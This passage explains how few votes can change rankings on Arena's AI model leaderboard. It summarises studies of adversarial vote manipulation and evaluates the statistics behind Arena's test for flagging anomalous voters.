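Any close result depends on some of the votes behind it, and a search will find them. That doesn't show that those votes were wrong, and the worst-case count is not a probability. Expressing the count as a share of all votes can make a large leaderboard look more fragile than it is. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard by 7 points and had about 4,255 votes. If its battles were evenly matched and equally weighted, removing about 86 of its wins would erase the lead. That is 2% of its own votes,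 but only 0.001% of the 9.2 million on the leaderboard.

Counting how few votes can change the ranking is most useful when there is reason to suspect that votes are systematically missing or faulty. For example, Arena's filter for duplicate prompts removes about 10% of votes, and not at random. If two votes can decide first place, so can a small change to that filter. Confidence intervals don't account for the choice of filter. The usual ones also assume that votes are independent, but a search for influential votes doesn't require that assumption. An arena could use the search to find votes worth inspecting, but deleting the ones that look odd could remove honest disagreement.

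### Votes meant to change the ranking

Someone trying to manipulate a leaderboard can't delete other people's votes, so they would have to add new ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study by Huang and colleagues carried out with Arena's developers, estimated that roughly a thousand votes could shift a model's place if a site had no adequate defences. They tested this on an offline copy of the leaderboard. They also cite work by Min and colleagues (2025) in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings.

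Both figures are far above the two votes in the worst-case search, but they are small for a site with millions of votes. They also depend on how close the models are and how many votes each one has, so the number of votes needed to gain a place on today's leaderboard could be different. At the time of the first study, Arena said it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings.

Arena already had bot protection, limits on how quickly people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. It was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a check that the visitor is human. According to the study, the defences made manipulation substantially more expensive. They also inconvenience honest voters, and an arena that depends on volunteers may lose some who don't want to log in.

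Votes can distort a ranking even when no one intends to cheat. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Arena's test for unusual voters

The test that Chiang and colleagues proposed compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. It codes a vote as 1 if the voter preferred the second model listed in the pair and 0 if she preferred the first, then calculates:

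p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high as hers) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

Suppose 99 people have voted on a pair and nine preferred the second model. A new voter who also prefers it gets p = 10/100, or 0.1. One such vote means little, so the test combines all her votes so far:

M = −2 × (sum of the natural logarithms of her p values)

A voter who casts ten votes, each with p = 0.1, has an M of 46. An ordinary voter's M would exceed 35 after ten votes at most about 2% of the time, so the test would flag the first voter if it checked her at that point. It checks each person at five random points within their first 100 votes, so that no one can behave well only when being checked. The 2% comes from dividing the overall error rate α, set at 0.1, equally among the five checks.

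The published formula can detect an unusual vote only if it favors the second model in the pair, because a vote for the first model always gets p = 1. The result therefore depends on which model is listed first. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, adopted the same formula.

Chiang and colleagues checked the test on the 25 users mentioned earlier who sent meaningless prompts, and on 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each.

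| Setting | Anomalous users caught | Normal users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| α = 0.3 | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The reported true positive rate is 90%, but at the stricter setting the test caught only about half of the anomalous users. The 90% seems to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 out of 14. That share is high because half the people in the trial were anomalous. With the same error rates, if only 100 of 10,000 voters were anomalous, the test would flag 52 of them and 396 normal voters.

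The false-alarm rate is very uncertain, since one mistake among 25 people could mean a true rate of up to about 20%. The trial also selected people for their odd prompts, so it doesn't show how well the test would catch someone who writes sensible prompts but votes dishonestly. As with am-ELO, the test could count unusual but sincere tastes against a voter. On this evidence, a flag justifies reviewing someone's votes but not discarding them automatically.
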